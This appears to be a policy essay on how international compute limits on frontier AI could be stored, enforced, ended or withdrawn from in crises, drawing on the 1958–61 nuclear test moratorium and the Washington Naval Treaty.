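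Schelling feared that storing warheads apart from their missiles would give an attacker more ways to disable the force, because the attacker could destroy the missile, the warhead or the road between them. A state that put its idle chips in a few inspected warehouses would likewise show its rival where to strike, and might want to take them out of storage as soon as a crisis began.

Moving chips to civilian work avoids most of the waste. IFP, an American think tank, proposes a similar shift during a slowdown in automated AI research, with more compute used to run existing models and develop new applications. A government that wanted to restart would have to take computing power from hospitals, banks and other customers, which would cost it money and attract attention. But it could do so within days, and until then the chips would make existing models more useful, including to the armed forces.

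Dismantling chips gives the longest warning of a breakout, provided that governments also control the factories that could replace them. However, it leaves any hidden reserve intact and makes it more valuable. A complying state that had destroyed its own chips could not match a breakout by restarting, so dismantling is safest at the end of a reduction, after inspectors have had years to look for undeclared chips.

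Plan A combines storage with destruction. The United States and China would each keep a "cold storage" reserve of compute, roughly in proportion to what they had before the deal. American companies would build their later data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and Chinese companies would build theirs in Canada. If the deal broke down, the owners would destroy the new data centres as they left, and both countries would fall back on their reserves. Plan A predicts that this would be safer than putting the sites at home, where each side might fight to keep them.

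Forethought doubts that governments would destroy a cheater's data centres. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres, but it would expect to lose its own in return. It would give up an enormous part of its economy without catching up, since the Americans could first copy their best models elsewhere. China would also go from having about half as much compute as the United States to a tenth as much. A Chinese leader might reasonably decide to race instead, and an American leader who foresaw this would not be deterred from cheating.

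One fix Forethought raises is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres automatically when they detect a violation. This would make the threat more believable, but it would also make a false alarm far more dangerous. It would also go against what Trump and Xi reportedly agreed in Shenzhen about human involvement in major military operations.

Forethought leans towards banning new chip factories and data centres instead, and letting AI improve slowly through better software. It acknowledges that developers would have less scope to choose safer designs that need more compute, and that software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does. But stability in a crisis is a strong reason to stop the build-up first, because governments could later lift a construction ban that proved unnecessary but would find it very hard to destroy data centres that companies had already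 built.

### How an agreement would end

Plan A cites an estimate by a colleague of its author that an international slowdown has about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or seriously weakening within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, the chance over five years would be about 29 percent. The estimate is a judgement, but it suggests that negotiators should think about the end of an agreement before they sign it.

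*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys how earlier agreements on weapons and the environment end, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement. None of them sets criteria for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly explain how a dissatisfied state can leave. A temporary limit on AI would therefore need a new kind of provision, since its supporters want it to end when development has become safe.

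Finke wants the condition for lifting the limit to track the level of risk, be easy to verify and leave governments enough freedom that they do not break the agreement. These aims conflict, which makes the condition hard to write. Anyone can check whether five years have passed, but that does not show whether lifting the limit is safe. A council of experts could judge safety, but governments might not accept its decision. A rule that lifted the limit after a period without AI accidents would give anyone who wanted to prolong the limit a reason to cause an accident.

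A fixed expiry date also gives developers a reason to prepare. Those who expect a limit to end in a year will buy chips, design the next model and collect its data so that they can start training at full speed on the first day. Near the end of the limit, a breakout would no longer have time to succeed, so developers would be less tempted to train early and more tempted to stockpile, which may be legal. Finke notes that governments might have to extend the restrictions to cover these preparations, and that companies and other interested groups would concentrate their lobbying on the renewal date.

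Finke suggests a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, subject to the parties' approval. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. Each government could therefore veto an extension, so a crisis in the fifth year could end the limit even if neither side had planned to leave.

A state could also withdraw early because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke bases the notice period on a case in which a country outside the agreement gets enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took around four months, and members would need to be free to respond by the time the outside country finished its own. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a study of 86 international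 agreements.

Washington would want to leave the treaty quickly if an outsider was catching up, but would want as much warning as possible if China was leaving. The treaty could set different notice periods for the two cases. It could also shorten the notice period as data centres became quicker to build, although a rival would then have to respond more quickly too.

### Giving notice during a crisis

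If, during a standoff over Taiwan, Beijing gave four months' notice before resuming large-scale AI training, Washington would probably treat the notice as a threat. It might suspect that China had begun training in secret months earlier and was using the notice as cover. Even if Washington believed Beijing, officials who wanted to sabotage Chinese data centres would know how long they had before training could resume.

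Leaving a freeze without notice could be worse than announcing the exit four months ahead. A government planning a breakout has little to gain from giving notice, because its rival would use the four months to prepare. Notice gives both sides the same starting date, which removes much of the reward for going first. It also leaves time to reconsider. In June 1993, North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty a day before it was due to take effect. The dispute continued, and North Korea announced its withdrawal again in 2003, but the notice period had given diplomats time to negotiate.

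Some treaties restrict withdrawal in wartime. Under the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a state that gives notice must wait 12 months, and if it is then involved in an armed conflict, it remains bound until the conflict ends. No state with nuclear weapons has joined that treaty, so nobody knows whether a major power would obey this rule. A government that wanted to leave a compute limit during a war, but was barred from withdrawing, might break the limit instead.

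Schelling describes making military preparations in a crisis either so discreet that they do not alarm the enemy or so visible that the enemy can see when they are not happening. He thought strategists had mostly concluded that it was best to need few such preparations. For compute, this favours keeping some restart capacity permanently ready at declared sites, with inspectors watching, rather than bringing chips out of storage when tension rises. The two sides could also hold annual restart drills on fixed dates, so that a government that saw engineers switching on a sealed hall that week would have less reason to panic.

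### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

The Soviet Union announced on 31 March 1958 that it would stop nuclear tests, just after finishing a series of them. The United States and Britain continued testing, and Soviet tests resumed in the autumn. On 31 October, the three countries opened talks in Geneva on a permanent ban. After two more Soviet tests in the first days of November, none of the three exploded a nuclear device for almost 34 months, although they had no treaty and no inspectors. France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

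In July 1961, as the dispute over Berlin worsened, Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that nuclear testing would resume. East Germany began to build the Berlin Wall on 13 August. The Soviet government announced its decision to resume testing at the end of August, and the first explosion followed on 1 September. Over the next two months or so, the Soviet Union carried out more than 50 tests, including the largest nuclear explosion in history, of about 50 megatons. The United States resumed underground tests on 15 September but did not test in the atmosphere until 25 April 1962.

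The moratorium shows that rivals can keep to an unverified halt for longer than most people would expect, but also that one of them can secretly prepare to end it and then do so at the worst point of a crisis. After the moratorium ended, the United States took almost eight months to resume atmospheric tests, even though it had kept its laboratories and scientists. After the 1963 ban on such tests, it spent money to stay ready to resume them.

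The case is less useful for predicting how a restart would affect a compute crisis. The resumed nuclear tests increased tension, and American and Soviet tanks faced each other in Berlin that October, but the tests did not threaten either side's ability to retaliate. A restart of AI training might frighten a rival more if its leaders believed that the next model would be decisive. Each side could also detect the other's atmospheric tests with the right instruments, so neither had to wonder for long whether the other had begun. A training run might go unnoticed for months, so an unverified halt on training would probably be more fragile.

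### The Washington Naval Treaty

The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922. It limited each country's total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers to 525,000 tons for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 for France and Italy. With a few exceptions, they could not start building new ones for ten years, and no new one could exceed 35,000 tons.

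A dispute over which ships counted as finished almost prevented the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The Americans wanted to scrap every unfinished battleship, including Japan's *Mutsu*. The Japanese insisted it was complete, since it had entered service a few weeks before the conference opened. They kept it, and in return the United States finished two more ships and Britain built two new ones. A developer that completed a training run just before a freeze might win a similar exception, and its rivals would want compensation.

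Japan had asked for 70 percent of American tonnage and settled for 60. American codebreakers were reading the Japanese negotiators' instructions and knew Japan would give way. In return, Japan gained a promise that the United States and Britain would not build new fortifications at many of their Pacific bases. As the laggard, Japan thus accepted a fixed inferiority for a while in exchange for safety close to home. Many Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and by the mid-1930s their government was demanding equality.

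After the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, navies competed by building the ships it still allowed. They built cruisers up to the 10,000-ton limit, and the United States and Japan converted unfinished capital ships into aircraft carriers, which were more important than battleships in the Second World War. A limit on training would similarly encourage governments to use their chips and engineers to run models, build military applications and improve algorithms.

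On 29 December 1934, Japan gave the required two years' notice, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936. The Japanese navy had started designing the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons, around the time Japan gave notice, and began to build it in November 1937. Finke fears similar preparation before a limit on AI expires.

Finke considers the treaty a relative success, despite violations, and would leave out the right of early withdrawal if no outsider could compete with the members. The treaty stopped a costly race in battleships for more than a decade. It is poor evidence that limits prevent or cause war, because Japan's invasion of Manchuria in 1931 and its war in China contributed more to the later conflict than the ratio did. The treaty's timetable for notice and expiry would also be too slow for compute. A battleship took years to build in a shipyard that spies could watch,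 so two years' warning was useful and nobody had to act within weeks. Two years' notice would be as useful under a compute limit only if members lacked the chips needed to restart, rather than merely having them switched off.
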